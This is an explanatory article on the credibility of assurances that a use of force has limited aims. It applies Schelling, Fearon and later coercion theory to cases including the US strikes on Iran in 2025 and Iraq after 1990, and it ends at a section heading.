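# Credibility of assurances that a use of force has limited aims

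## What an assurance of limited aims is, and what it asks the target to believe

An assurance of limited aims is a statement or act by which an attacker tells the target that it is using force for a limited purpose and will go no further. A state may give one when it bombs a weapons plant, punishes a border raid or tries to set back a nuclear program. The target has reason to doubt the assurance, since a state that meant to overthrow its government would gain by saying the same thing. Political scientists treat the problem as part of the theory of coercion, the study of how states use threats to change one another's behavior.

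On the evening of 21 June 2025, Washington time, American forces struck Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. At the Pentagon the next morning, a reporter asked the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether regime change was off the table. Hegseth answered that the mission "was not and has not been about regime change" (Iran Watch, *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2025).

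The reporter had asked about the future, but Hegseth described the mission up to that morning. To rely on his answer, Iran's leaders would have needed to know that he was describing the president's intentions accurately and that those intentions would not change if something unexpected happened in the coming weeks. They would also have had to consider Israel, which was still conducting its own campaign against Iran, because Hegseth did not speak for it. The rest of the briefing gave them little reason to take American statements at face value. Hegseth praised the misdirection behind the raid, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the bombers that had flown west over the Pacific as a decoy.

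### Threats and the promises inside them

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who separated two uses of military power in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force takes, holds or destroys something directly, and it needs only enough strength to overcome resistance. In coercion, the attacker threatens harm, or more harm, so that the victim will choose to do what the attacker wants. The harm has to be "avoidable by accommodation," because a victim who will suffer whatever he does has no reason to give way.

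Coercion takes two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep the target from doing something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make the target do something or stop what it is already doing. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, classes preventing a North Korean invasion of the South as a deterrent goal and getting the North to give up its nuclear weapons as a compellent one.

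The raid of June 2025 combined brute force, deterrence and compellence. The bombing of Fordow was brute force, because wrecking an underground plant requires nothing of its owner. President Trump's warning that any Iranian retaliation would meet "force far greater" was deterrence. Hegseth's call for a negotiated settlement, made while the bombers were still flying home, was compellence. Iran's leaders could not have told from the damage how much of each the raid involved. Schelling thought that the difference between coercion and brute force lay as often in the intent as in the instrument. In his example, the American campaigns against the Comanches were brute force when the aim was to exterminate them and coercion when the aim was to make them behave by raiding their villages, though the losses might have looked much the same to the Comanches.

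Later work builds on an argument in the book's next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*. Schelling points out there that the threat "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't." Without that second half, the listener gains nothing by stopping, and stopping may even be dangerous. Schelling noted that an enemy who believes an attack is coming in any case has more reason to do what the threat was supposed to prevent, and to do it sooner. Pauly calls the promise inside the threat coercive assurance. Monteiro (2010), in *Why U.S. Power Does Not Deter Challenges*, wrote that a state must persuade its foes that it will punish them "if and only if" they defy it.

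Schelling believed that deterrence conveys this promise more easily than compellence does, mainly because a deterring state can demonstrate its restraint over time. A state that threatens to fire on anyone who crosses a line keeps its promise every day that nobody crosses and nobody fires. With compellence, if a state demands that the target move back a mile, the target wants to know whether a demand for a second mile will follow, but the state cannot show restraint after compliance until the target has complied. The only exception Schelling allowed was for a state with a long record of keeping its word.

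Schelling also thought that compellent threats are vaguer than deterrent ones about where they end. A trip-wire marks the forbidden ground by its position, whereas an advancing force shows only a direction. He imagined a Western expedition to relieve Budapest in 1956, during the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising. If the Soviets had given way at first, the goal might have grown from the city to the whole of Hungary, and then to somewhere else. He saw the same difficulty for the Communist side at Quemoy, an island near the Chinese mainland that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held. The Eisenhower administration had announced that its response to an attack on Quemoy might depend on whether the attack was a prelude to an assault on Formosa (Taiwan). If the Chinese Communists took that seriously, Schelling argued, it was up to them to design an operation that visibly stopped short of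 Formosa. An attacker with limited aims has to build the limit into the attack, because the target and its friends cannot see it otherwise.

Schelling complained that governments dwell on what they will do if the enemy misbehaves and neglect to say what behavior would satisfy them. The habit has lasted. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), finds that US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) traces scholars' neglect of assurances to the Cold War. Both superpowers faced nuclear destruction, so each could assume that the other would not attack an adversary that had complied, and researchers concentrated on explaining what made threats believable.

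An assurance of limited aims overlaps with coercive assurance, but the two are not identical. Coercive assurance is always tied to a demand, while an attacker that relies on brute force may demand nothing. It may only want to destroy a reactor, which it can do without the target's cooperation. But the target can then fire missiles at the attacker's bases or rush to build a weapon from whatever survived. The attacker needs a good deal of cooperation from the target to avoid these responses, which is why a state that has just taken what it wanted by force will still explain that its aims were limited.

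### Four limits an attacker may promise

Hegseth's briefing contained four different limits, though he did not set them out as a list:

- A limit on ends concerns what the attacker is trying to achieve: the mission was not about regime change.
- A limit on extent concerns what the attacker will hit: "this is nuclear sites," Hegseth told reporters.
- A limit on time concerns how long the attack will last: the operation was "most certainly not open ended."
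- A limit on conditions concerns what the target must do, or refrain from doing, for the attack to stop. Trump's warning about retaliation implied that if Iran held its fire the United States would too.

Only the last of these had the form of a threat, and the assurance in it was the unspoken half that Schelling described.

A target can believe one such promise and reject another. The promise about extent was the easiest for Iran to check, at least for the night of the strike. The Pentagon's own news service reported that American forces had used about 75 guided weapons, including fourteen 30,000-pound bunker-busting bombs (Olay, *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*, 2025). The Iranians knew where the weapons had landed, and the pattern supported the claim that this was a raid on nuclear facilities. It was much weaker evidence of limited ends, because a state planning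 to bring down the government might well begin by striking the same facilities.

Believing that American aims were limited could even have made Iran's leaders doubt that the war would be limited in time. Caine had just said that it was far too early to comment on what might remain of the nuclear program. If Washington sincerely cared only about that program, it would have reason to return if something had survived, and again if Iran rebuilt. Hegseth left room for a return when he denied that the war was open-ended but added that this did not limit the American ability to respond. Limits on time are easy to extend in any case. During the later American campaign against Iran, in March 2026, The Commercial Dispatch quoted Hegseth's estimate of its length as "Four weeks, two weeks, six weeks."

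Conditions raise a different difficulty, because the target may doubt its own ability to meet them. Hegseth and Caine warned Iran's regional proxies as well as Iran. Tehran could have fully believed that the bombing was over as long as nobody attacked American troops, and still have worried that a militia in Iraq would attack them without asking. The limits also depend on one another. *America's Delicate Dance Between Deterrence and Assurance*, in The National Interest, describes an exercise whose participants tried to assure North Korea that its survival was guaranteed if it chose not to retaliate, while recognizing how hard such limited intentions are to signal. Their message combined a limit on ends with a condition, and a government that disbelieved the promise of survival would have had little reason to meet the condition.

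### How these assurances differ from other promises

Diplomats and scholars also use "assurance" for several other things. Bowen and Lentini cite a broad definition by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, under which security assurances are attempts to convince another state that the sender either will not cause or will not allow harm to that state's security. An assurance of limited aims does not fit either half of that definition well, because the sender is harming the recipient while asking it to believe that the harm will stay within a limit.

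Pauly distinguishes assurances by their basic message. A security guarantee to an ally means "I will defend you," and the ally worries that the guarantor will fail to act. The target of a limited strike worries instead that the attacker will keep acting. Reassurance of an adversary in peacetime means "I mean you no harm." It aims to calm the fear that each side's defensive arms arouse in the other, and a state that has just bombed the target can hardly offer it. Coercive assurance, "if you comply, I will not harm you," comes closest to an assurance of limited aims. None of these is an inducement, which Pauly defines as a pledge to provide a benefit. An attacker who stops bombing spares the target further pain but gives it nothing it lacked before the attack.

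### Lying now and changing course later

The target can doubt each of the four limits in two ways. It may suspect that the attacker is lying, already intends to go further, and hopes to keep the defenders quiet in the meantime. In 1941, for example, Japan's diplomats went on negotiating in Washington after Tokyo had decided on war. Or the target may accept that the attacker means what it says today but fear that it will want something else later. Schelling drew the same distinction for threats, noting that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make threats sincerely and later change their minds. Theorists treat the first doubt as a problem of cheap talk, a statement that a liar can make as easily as an honest speaker, and the second as a commitment problem, in which the speaker will later have no interest in keeping a promise it made sincerely.

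Evidence about an attacker's current aims may not show whether those aims will change. An Iranian agent in the White House on 21 June 2025 might have found out whether the president was planning to overthrow the government in Tehran, but could not have reported on decisions that nobody had yet made. Before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's nuclear program under the bargain of 2003, he asked Washington more than once to promise that it would not try to overthrow him, and as Cebul and colleagues recount, he got that promise. Even perfect knowledge of American intentions in 2003 would not have warned him that the United States would intervene against him in 2011, under a different president and in the middle of a Libyan civil war.

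Fighting gives an attacker reasons to revise its aims. Schelling warned that merely starting a coercive campaign disturbs the situation and brings "opportunity and temptation to reexamine our aims." The June raid shows how this can happen even when an attack goes to plan. Caine told reporters that Iran's fighters had not flown and that he knew of no shots at the strike force. An administration that had sincerely wanted one raid now had reason to think that further raids would be less risky than it had feared, and Iran's leaders could work that out too. By March 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and OPB's *Hegseth* (2026) reports the secretary again denying that this was a regime-change war and adding that "the regime sure did change." Iranians who had distrusted him in June could feel vindicated, though the later war is consistent with either a lie in June or a later change of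 mind.

A target can act on an assurance without being certain of it. In *When Do Threats Work?* Pauly describes every concession as a bet that the coercer will withhold punishment, and he argues that targets accept longer odds when the punishment is more severe. The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to retaliate after a limited strike. If it is sure that the bombers will return whatever it does, it loses little by firing its missiles while it still has them, but if it thinks there is a reasonable chance that the attacker will keep its word, it may do better to wait.

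## Why an attacker's word alone proves little, and what makes a signal costly

Whether a target should wait depends on how likely it thinks the attacker is to stop. The attacker knows its own plans, but the political scientist James Fearon explained why telling the target about them would prove little. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders fail to reach one, and he found only two answers convincing. Leaders have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they cannot commit themselves to keep the bargain later. A target that hears an assurance of limited aims therefore has to worry both that the attacker is misrepresenting its plans and that it will not keep its word later.

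### Private information and the reason to misstate it

Private information is what a government knows about its own strength, plans or willingness to fight that the other side cannot observe. It should not cause a war by itself, because leaders who want to avoid a damaging mistake could tell each other what they know. Fearon asks why the Germans in July 1914 did not just ask Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Russia volunteered an answer on 21 July, when its foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." A Russia that meant to fight and a Russia that only hoped to scare Austria off would have used much the same words, so the warning did little to change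 German minds.

Fearon's formal model has two states, A and B. A can seize some share of whatever is in dispute, and B then either accepts the loss or goes to war. A does not know how costly B would find a war. Before A moves, B can say anything it likes, at no cost, about which interests it would fight for. If some announcements led A to take less, every type of B, even the one least willing to fight, would make the announcement that led A to take the least, so A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that unless A chooses at random how much to take, it will take the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war will be the same as if B had said nothing.

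In this model B wants to look tougher than it may be, whereas an attacker who professes limited aims wants to look less dangerous. Fearon recognized this incentive too, noting that states sometimes hide their willingness to fight to avoid appearing the aggressor or to protect a first strike. His example is the German chancellor in the same crisis, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who feared that the British public and Germany's Social Democrats would turn against him if they learned how strongly Germany was backing Austria. He therefore pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. Fearon thinks this may be why Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw no need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down. A target that believes a false assurance similarly risks losing time to respond.

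The model's logic still applies when the roles change. If the target would hold its fire whenever an attacker claimed to have limited aims, an attacker with unlimited aims would make the same claim. The claim therefore gives the target no reason to hold its fire.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented for illustration. A state has just suffered a strike and must choose between absorbing it and fighting back. Its losses depend on which kind of attacker it faces.

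| | Attacker's aims are limited | Attacker's aims are unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Target absorbs the strike | 10 | 100 |
| Target fights | 40 | 40 |

Absorbing the strike is much better than fighting if the attacker's aims are limited, but much worse if they are unlimited, because the attacker will then use the lull to complete the attack. Let *p* be the target's estimate of the probability that the attacker's aims are limited. The expected loss from absorbing is 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 90*p*, and the loss from fighting is 40 in either case. Absorbing is better only when 100 − 90*p* < 40, so *p* must be greater than two-thirds.

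Suppose the target starts out thinking the two kinds of attacker equally likely. Absorbing the attack then has an expected loss of 55, so the target fights. Both kinds of attacker would declare that their aims are limited, so hearing this declaration leaves *p* at one half. The target still fights, even if the declaration is true. In that case, neither side wanted the war, and the target loses 40 when it could have lost 10 by absorbing the attack.

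Next, suppose that 90 percent of limited attackers would perform some act, but only 30 percent of unlimited ones would. Out of 100 attackers, 50 of each kind, the target would see the act from 45 limited attackers and 15 unlimited ones. A target that sees the act should therefore put the probability that the attacker is limited at 45 out of 60, or 75 percent. Its expected loss from absorbing falls to 32.5, so it absorbs. This is still a gamble, because a quarter of the attackers who perform the act are unlimited. Of the 40 attackers who do not perform it, only five are limited, so an attacker who offers assurances but omits the act leaves the target more suspicious than before, with *p* at 12.5 percent.

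The more the target distrusts the attacker, the stronger the signal the attacker needs. A target that began with *p* at one quarter would move only to one half after seeing the same act, and it would still fight. It would reach the two-thirds mark only if limited attackers were at least six times as likely as unlimited ones to perform the act. For the target that began at one half, twice as likely would have been enough.

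### The condition for a signal that separates the two

In the ideal case, called full separation, every limited attacker sends the signal and no unlimited attacker does, so the target learns for certain which it faces. This requires the signal to cost a limited attacker less than it gains when the target absorbs the strike instead of fighting, but to cost an unlimited attacker more than it would gain by deceiving the target. As Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a signal is credible because of what it would cost a liar, and it need not cost an honest sender anything.

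Spending money usually won't distinguish a limited attacker from an unlimited one. The unlimited attacker often has more to gain from a passive target, since most of its campaign is still ahead. Suppose the target's passivity is worth 20 to a limited attacker, whose bases escape retaliation, and 50 to an unlimited one, which also gets to strike again before the defenders are ready. Both would spend 10 to secure that passivity, only the unlimited attacker would spend 30, and neither would spend 60, so no equal expense can single out the limited attacker. The signal has to be something the unlimited attacker would lose more by sending. A limited attacker might lose only 5 by sending home an invasion force, because it never meant to invade, while an unlimited one might lose 80, because it cannot achieve its aims without that force.

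### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their messages costly. A leader who sinks costs spends money at the outset, for instance by mobilizing troops, and cannot recover it whatever happens next. A leader who ties his hands spends nothing at first but will suffer later if he does not follow through, typically because he has made a public commitment that voters at home would punish him for breaking. Tying hands is attractive to an honest leader because he expects to keep his commitment and avoid the penalty. A bluffer must either carry out a commitment he did not mean or accept the penalty.

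Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's pair of tied hands and sunk costs is incomplete. He classifies costs by when they fall and by whether they depend on what the signaler does afterwards, and adds two kinds. Installment costs fall in the future whatever the signaler does, like the expense of running a nuclear base on an ally's soil once it exists. A state incurs reducible costs now but can recover them by doing what it said it would do. In his experiments, all four kinds raised credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) provides some evidence that practicing politicians respond to Fearon's original pair. In its survey experiment on members of the Israeli Knesset, both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved they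 judged a leader to be.

Resolve is a willingness to fight, but an attacker with limited aims also needs the target to believe that it will go no further than those aims. Fearon's 1995 article listed five common ways to make an announcement costly. A state can buy arms, call up its army, enter a formal alliance, keep forces abroad, or arrange for its leaders to suffer politically at home if they break their word. All but the last would tend to leave the state better prepared for war. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) models mobilization as something a state pays for whatever happens and that also improves its chances of winning. Mobilizing is therefore a plausible way to show that a state will fight if refused. But it also makes the attacker more able to go beyond its stated aims, and the target is still unsure whether it will.

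Yoder's article helps explain the mismatch. He compares two errors that lead to conflicts neither side wanted. In the first, a state overestimates another's hostility and arms or fights when it could have cooperated. In the second, a state underestimates its opponent's willingness to fight and refuses a deal it should have taken. A state tries to correct the first error by showing that its goals are compatible with the other's, and the second by showing that they clash. An attacker who makes a limited strike and warns against retaliation has to do both at once. Yoder calls this signaling intermediate compatibility. The target must think the attacker is hostile enough to carry out its threat but not so hostile that it will attack whatever the target does.

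He also separates how much a state wants from how badly it wants it. An attacker with limited aims claims to want little but to want it very badly. Military action that takes great effort or risk is good evidence for the second claim. The American raid of June 2025 showed that Washington would go to great trouble and accept some risk over Iran's nuclear program, but a government bent on overthrowing Iran's leaders would have done at least as much.

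To signal restraint credibly, an attacker therefore has to give up either the means to go further or the freedom to do so. It gives up means if it sends home forces that only a longer war would require. It gives up freedom if it accepts a penalty for continuing that is larger than what even the most ambitious attacker would hope to win. Yoder lists peacetime equivalents that scholars have proposed, including cutting one's own forces, signing arms control agreements, preferring defensive weapons to offensive ones, and passing up easy chances to expand. In a limited strike, the counterpart to passing up such chances is leaving alone a valuable target that the attacker could easily hit.

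Such signals can leave the sender less able to defend itself, a drawback that signals of resolve often lack. A resolved state that buys more weapons can use them, so it recovers part of the expense. A restrained state that withdraws a carrier group has fewer aircraft to protect its troops in the region if the target retaliates or a third country takes advantage. Yoder argues that this discourages honest senders from giving strong signals, and that dishonest senders are willing to copy the weaker ones that remain. In the worked example, the 90 percent would fall and the 30 percent would rise. He concludes that reassurance is harder than showing resolve, but not impossible.

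### When a threat needs an assurance beside it

Given these costs, a state might prefer to do without assurances where it can. Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, model when it can do so. In their account, threats are almost always useful. There is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat raises the minimum the threatening state will accept, which lets it secure a better settlement within that range. An assurance lowers the minimum that the state giving it will accept, so a state has reason to give one only if the alternative is war.

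In the model, that danger arises when one side values intermediate outcomes so little that a compromise is hardly worth having, or when power is shifting, so that a side that gives way now will be less able to resist the next demand. Yoder, drawing on the same model, adds that the other side must be somewhat unsure how far the speaker's ambitions extend, and must be able to protect itself in a way that hurts the speaker. An attacker gains little by reassuring a target that can neither protect itself nor hurt the attacker.

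The same is true in the worked example. If the target had started out 80 percent confident that the attacker's aims were limited, its expected loss from absorbing the strike would have been 28, and it would have held its fire without any assurance. Assurances matter for targets that would otherwise fight, and those targets have the most reason to doubt them.

Kydd and McManus apply their model to the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, in which Hitler demanded the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, and discuss the part false assurances can play. The case closely fits the condition about shifting power, because Czechoslovakia's border fortifications stood on the land Hitler wanted, and giving it up would leave the country much less able to refuse him anything else. Hitler said publicly that it was his last territorial demand in Europe. Britain and France pressed the Czechs to yield, and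 German troops entered Prague the following March. Hitler needed to offer an assurance to get the land without a war, which gave him a reason to offer a false one.

Cebul and colleagues caution that the model makes assurances believable by assuming that leaders suffer politically at home for breaking public ones. If leaders would suffer little or not at all, as was surely true of Hitler, the model still shows when a state would want the target to believe an assurance, but it gives the target less reason to believe it.

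### When costless words can inform

Governments nevertheless put a great deal of effort into costless private messages, and other governments sometimes heed them. In 1876, when many people expected war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, Bismarck let the Russians know that Germany would not stand aside while Austria was crushed. He made no public commitment and moved no troops, yet from then on Russia took German support for Austria-Hungary into account (Trager 2024, *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*). This case is hard to explain with theories that say a signal must be visibly costly to be credible.

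Fearon acknowledged exceptions to his result. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons had shown that cheap talk can credibly convey a willingness to negotiate seriously in some bargaining. More generally, economists have found that costless messages can carry information if the speaker and listener share some interests. A limited attacker and its target do, since neither wants the raid to grow into a war.

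Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, also cites a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that cheap talk across several issues can be informative where talk about any one of them would not be. Yoder explains how this works in Trager's model, in which two states bargain over two issues and neither knows which one the other values more. A state that admits to caring less about one issue gives up its chance of getting its way on it, so its claims about the other issue are easier to believe. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to stand firm over Berlin more convincing.

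Repeated dealings also give states a reason to tell the truth. Fearon noted that his result changes if states expect to meet again in similar circumstances often enough to build reputations. The political scientist Anne Sartori built this idea into a theory of honest diplomacy. A state caught bluffing loses the use of diplomacy for a time because its rivals stop believing it. To avoid this, a state will often concede a minor dispute rather than bluff, so that its diplomats are more likely to be believed when something important comes up.

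These are good reasons to think that diplomatic language can be informative, but they mostly concern threats and priorities and apply poorly to an assurance of limited aims. Overlapping interests help only if an honest speaker and a liar would want the listener to react differently. Here both hope that the target will hold its fire, the limited attacker so that the fighting can end and the unlimited attacker so that the fighting will go better. Bismarck's warning was different because it was unwelcome to the Russians and might have driven them to look for friends elsewhere, so Germany had some reason not to give it unless it was true. An assurance of limited aims is what the target would like to hear, so an attacker risks much less by giving it.

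The argument from several issues has a related problem. An attacker that says it cares only about centrifuges, not about who governs the country, gives something up if it hoped to frighten the target into political concessions, but nothing if it intends to change the government by force next month. Yoder argues more generally that a state seeking to reassure has an incentive to misreport which issue motivates it and to name one the listener can accept. In the 1930s, for example, Germany told the Western powers that it was only reuniting ethnic Germans.

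Repeated dealings discourage deception only if the deceived party survives to retaliate. Fearon illustrates this limit with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. However long they expect to be neighbors, the prospect of future dealings cannot restrain them, because the one who trusts wrongly will be dead. A government that fears overthrow is in much the same position. Other governments would remember the lie, and an attacker that needs their trust may care about its record. But a target that relies on this is staking its survival on how much the attacker values its reputation with other governments.

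### Why a sincere promise may not last

So far the difficulty has been to discover what the attacker wants. Fearon showed that wars can occur even when everyone knows this. In his account of commitment problems, the states know each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, but their power does.

He supposes that state A proposes a division of the disputed goods in every period, and that state B either accepts it or fights a war whose winner decides the division from then on. He also supposes that A's chance of winning is about to rise. For illustration, suppose the goods are worth 1 a year to whoever holds them, both states value benefits in each year at nine-tenths of the same benefits a year earlier, and a war reduces B's payoff by 2. A's chance of winning is 30 percent this year and will be 70 percent from next year on.

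B reasons backwards from next year, when a war would be worth only 1 to it in total. A will then offer B just enough to match that, a tenth of the goods each year. A cannot commit to offering more, because nobody can make it keep its word once it is stronger. Even if A gave B all of this year's goods, B would get 1 now plus 0.9 for the years to come, or 1.9 in total. Fighting now, while B still has a 70 percent chance of winning, is worth 5. So B fights, although both states could have done better under a bargain they could enforce. *War as a Commitment Problem*, a 2006 article by the political scientist Robert Powell, is a standard treatment of how shifting power can cause war in this way without any hidden information.

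A limited strike can itself shift the balance of power, because an attacker that destroys radars, aircraft or missiles on the way to a weapons plant then faces a weaker opponent. If the attacker had limited its aims only because going further was dangerous, it could sincerely promise to stop at the plant and then find that the raid had removed its reason for stopping. Yoder describes a similar problem with rising powers, whose good behavior while they are weak may show only that they have no choice.

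Changes in a state's power and changes in its preferences weaken its promises in different ways. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their "power shift problem" is that a cost large enough to restrain a state today may be trivial beside what it could gain once it is much stronger. Their "type shift problem" is that the state's preferences may change, because officials leave and their successors want different things, and those who remain may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Standard signaling models assume that a sender's "type", the hidden characteristics that the signal is supposed to reveal, stays fixed. Patell and Guest show formally that a signal that would be credible from a sender of fixed type can fail when the type may change.

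Under these conditions, a target could have perfect proof that the attacker is sincere and still be right to fight. In the bargaining example, B already knows everything about A's motives, so it would learn nothing from a signal that revealed them. B could be better off waiting only if something changed what A will later be able to do or find worthwhile. Patell and Guest call steps that make going further difficult or impossible "foreclosure guarantees."

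Few attackers can convincingly give up the ability to attack again. An army can retreat behind a river and blow up the bridges, but air power is harder to give up. The American bombers that struck Fordow in June 2025 flew from the United States, so they could still have reached Iran even if every American base in the Middle East had been emptied.

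## Why stronger threats make assurances harder to believe

The United States can strike targets far from its own territory, which makes its threats of further bombing believable but also makes it hard to convince anyone that the bombing is over. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. The steps a coercer takes to make its threat more credible tend to make its promise of restraint less credible. He tested the idea on the nuclear programs of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran in *The Art of Coercion* (2025). If he is right, an attacker with limited aims can make its claim of restraint less believable by warning too forcefully against retaliation.

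### How often threats succeed

Strong states are surprisingly bad at coercion. Pauly collects three estimates of how often American threats have worked, which differ partly because they count different things. The rate was 18 percent in Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan's study of the American armed forces as a political instrument. It was 29 percent in Alexander George and William Simons's work on coercive diplomacy, a term George used for strategies that could combine threats with inducements, and 31 percent in Robert Art's later review of American coercive diplomacy. In Todd Sechser's data on military threats made by all countries between 1918 and 2001, the stronger side, measured by military spending, got what it demanded in 36 percent of cases. Alexander Downes found an average success rate of 35 percent across the major studies, so being stronger seems to have helped little, if at all.

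Threats against nuclear programs seem to succeed much more often than other threats. Pauly counts 21 attempts to coerce a state over its nuclear program and finds that 15, or 71 percent, won a concession. He includes any concession, however temporary, such as closing a facility or admitting inspectors, and a stricter definition would lower the figure. He also warns that the rate is not evidence for or against the assurance dilemma. Neither are the low success rates for other threats, because they show that strength is not enough without showing what else is needed.

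### What a stronger threat does to the promise inside it

A target compares the losses it expects from defying the coercer and from complying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would lose 100 if punished and 45 by making the concession. It sees a 60 percent chance of punishment if it defies and a 10 percent chance if it complies. Its expected loss is 60 from defiance and 55 from compliance (45 for the concession plus 10 for the remaining risk), so it complies. The coercer then brings up more forces. The target now sees a 90 percent chance of punishment if it defies, but also a 50 percent chance if it complies. Its expected loss is now 90 from defiance and 95 from compliance, so it refuses. The more credible threat failed because the added forces raised the expected chance of punishment more for compliance than for defiance.

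As a target's chance of being punished for defiance rises, its chance of being punished even if it complies might rise too, for several reasons. A state with overwhelming power has less to fear from a target it betrays, and troops mobilized to back a threat can also carry out an invasion. Allies strengthen a threat, but some may want more than the coercer does and be able to punish the target on their own. Legislation can make sanctions harsher while restricting a president's power to ease them, as the US Congress did with sanctions on Russia in 2017. Simply weakening the threat doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes defiance look safer.

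A coercer may see a benefit in punishing a target that has complied. In 1975, Cambodian forces seized an American ship, the *Mayaguez*, and Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the crew had been released. He wanted other potential hostage-takers to notice, and told colleagues that "we should not give the impression that we will stop."

### Why compliance may not end the punishment: Iraq after 1990

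Pauly gives three main reasons why a coercer may keep punishing its target even if it meant its promise. It may have tied several demands to one punishment, it may have partners with their own aims, or it may learn something from the target's concession that makes it angrier. His remedies are to separate the demands, control the partners and show the target what the coercer already knows. Iraq is an unusually good case for studying all three reasons because Saddam Hussein recorded meetings with his advisers and American forces captured the records in 2003.

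When a state makes several demands, a target that meets one may still be punished over another. Schelling noticed this problem in his own family, where his threats of anger lost their effect on one child when another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." Iran faced the same problem after the United States agreed in August 2023 to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in exchange for five American detainees. Iran released them in September, but before it could use the money, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again.

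UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A single set of sanctions covered all four programs, and relief depended on inspectors' findings. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, in the hope that the sanctions would end, but they stayed in place. When Saddam's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, brought him more questions about missiles in early 1995, Saddam complained that people were looking for the key to a file he had thought closed. Progress on one program did him little good while inspectors had doubts about another.

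A coercer's partners can ruin a bargain that the coercer wants to keep. In August 1757, during the Seven Years' War, the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of the British garrison at Fort William Henry and let it leave. His Native allies, who had come hundreds of miles with plunder as their only pay, regarded the terms as a betrayal and attacked the retreating column. The coalition against Iraq had a less violent version of this problem. France and Russia were willing to ease sanctions in stages, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Iraq's Tariq Aziz predicted that once Washington ran out of technical objections, it would find political ones. The Clinton administration would also have faced a hostile Congress if it had tried to loosen the sanctions much.

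The fear of confessing shaped Iraq's behavior from the beginning. In the spring of 1991 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, told the scientist preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration to include only activities that were already known. Iraq then secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons along with the records, so it could not later convincingly prove that they were gone. In August 1995 Kamil defected to Jordan and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence. Iraqi officials assumed their secrets were out and led inspectors to boxes of documents on his chicken farm. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this was a genuine attempt to come clean. At the time, however, the documents revealed a larger biological weapons effort than the UN had suspected, which persuaded Western governments that Iraq was a skilled liar.

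Saddam eventually told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998, they left in December, and American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days.

The tapes are strong evidence that a target will stop making concessions when it sees no reward for them, but weaker evidence that stronger threats cause targets to disbelieve assurances. By Pauly's own coding, the threat to Iraq was less severe in 1998 than in 1991 and no more credible, yet the promise of relief had lost most of its credibility. American policy is a simpler explanation. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright called for a successor government in 1997, and Congress made Saddam's removal official policy the following year. Pauly accepts that the size of the demand had become an obstacle by then. Phil Haun's book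 *Coercion, Survival, and War* offers this rival explanation in its introduction, attributing some failures of coercion to demands so severe that conceding them would endanger the target. Such a target might refuse even if it fully trusted the coercer to stop.

The military build-ups of 1990 and 2003 fit the trade-off better. In October 1990, as American forces gathered to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Saddam told a Soviet visitor that the siege of Iraq would continue whether or not he withdrew. In early 2003 the Pentagon warned the White House that troops sent to the region to make the threat credible could not stay at high readiness through the summer heat, so Washington had a reason to use them by spring. Iraqi officials who watched the troops arrive concluded that war was coming whatever Iraq did. They were probably right, since President Bush had said privately that American forces would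 enter Iraq even if Saddam left.

### Fear of the next demand, and fear of extreme means

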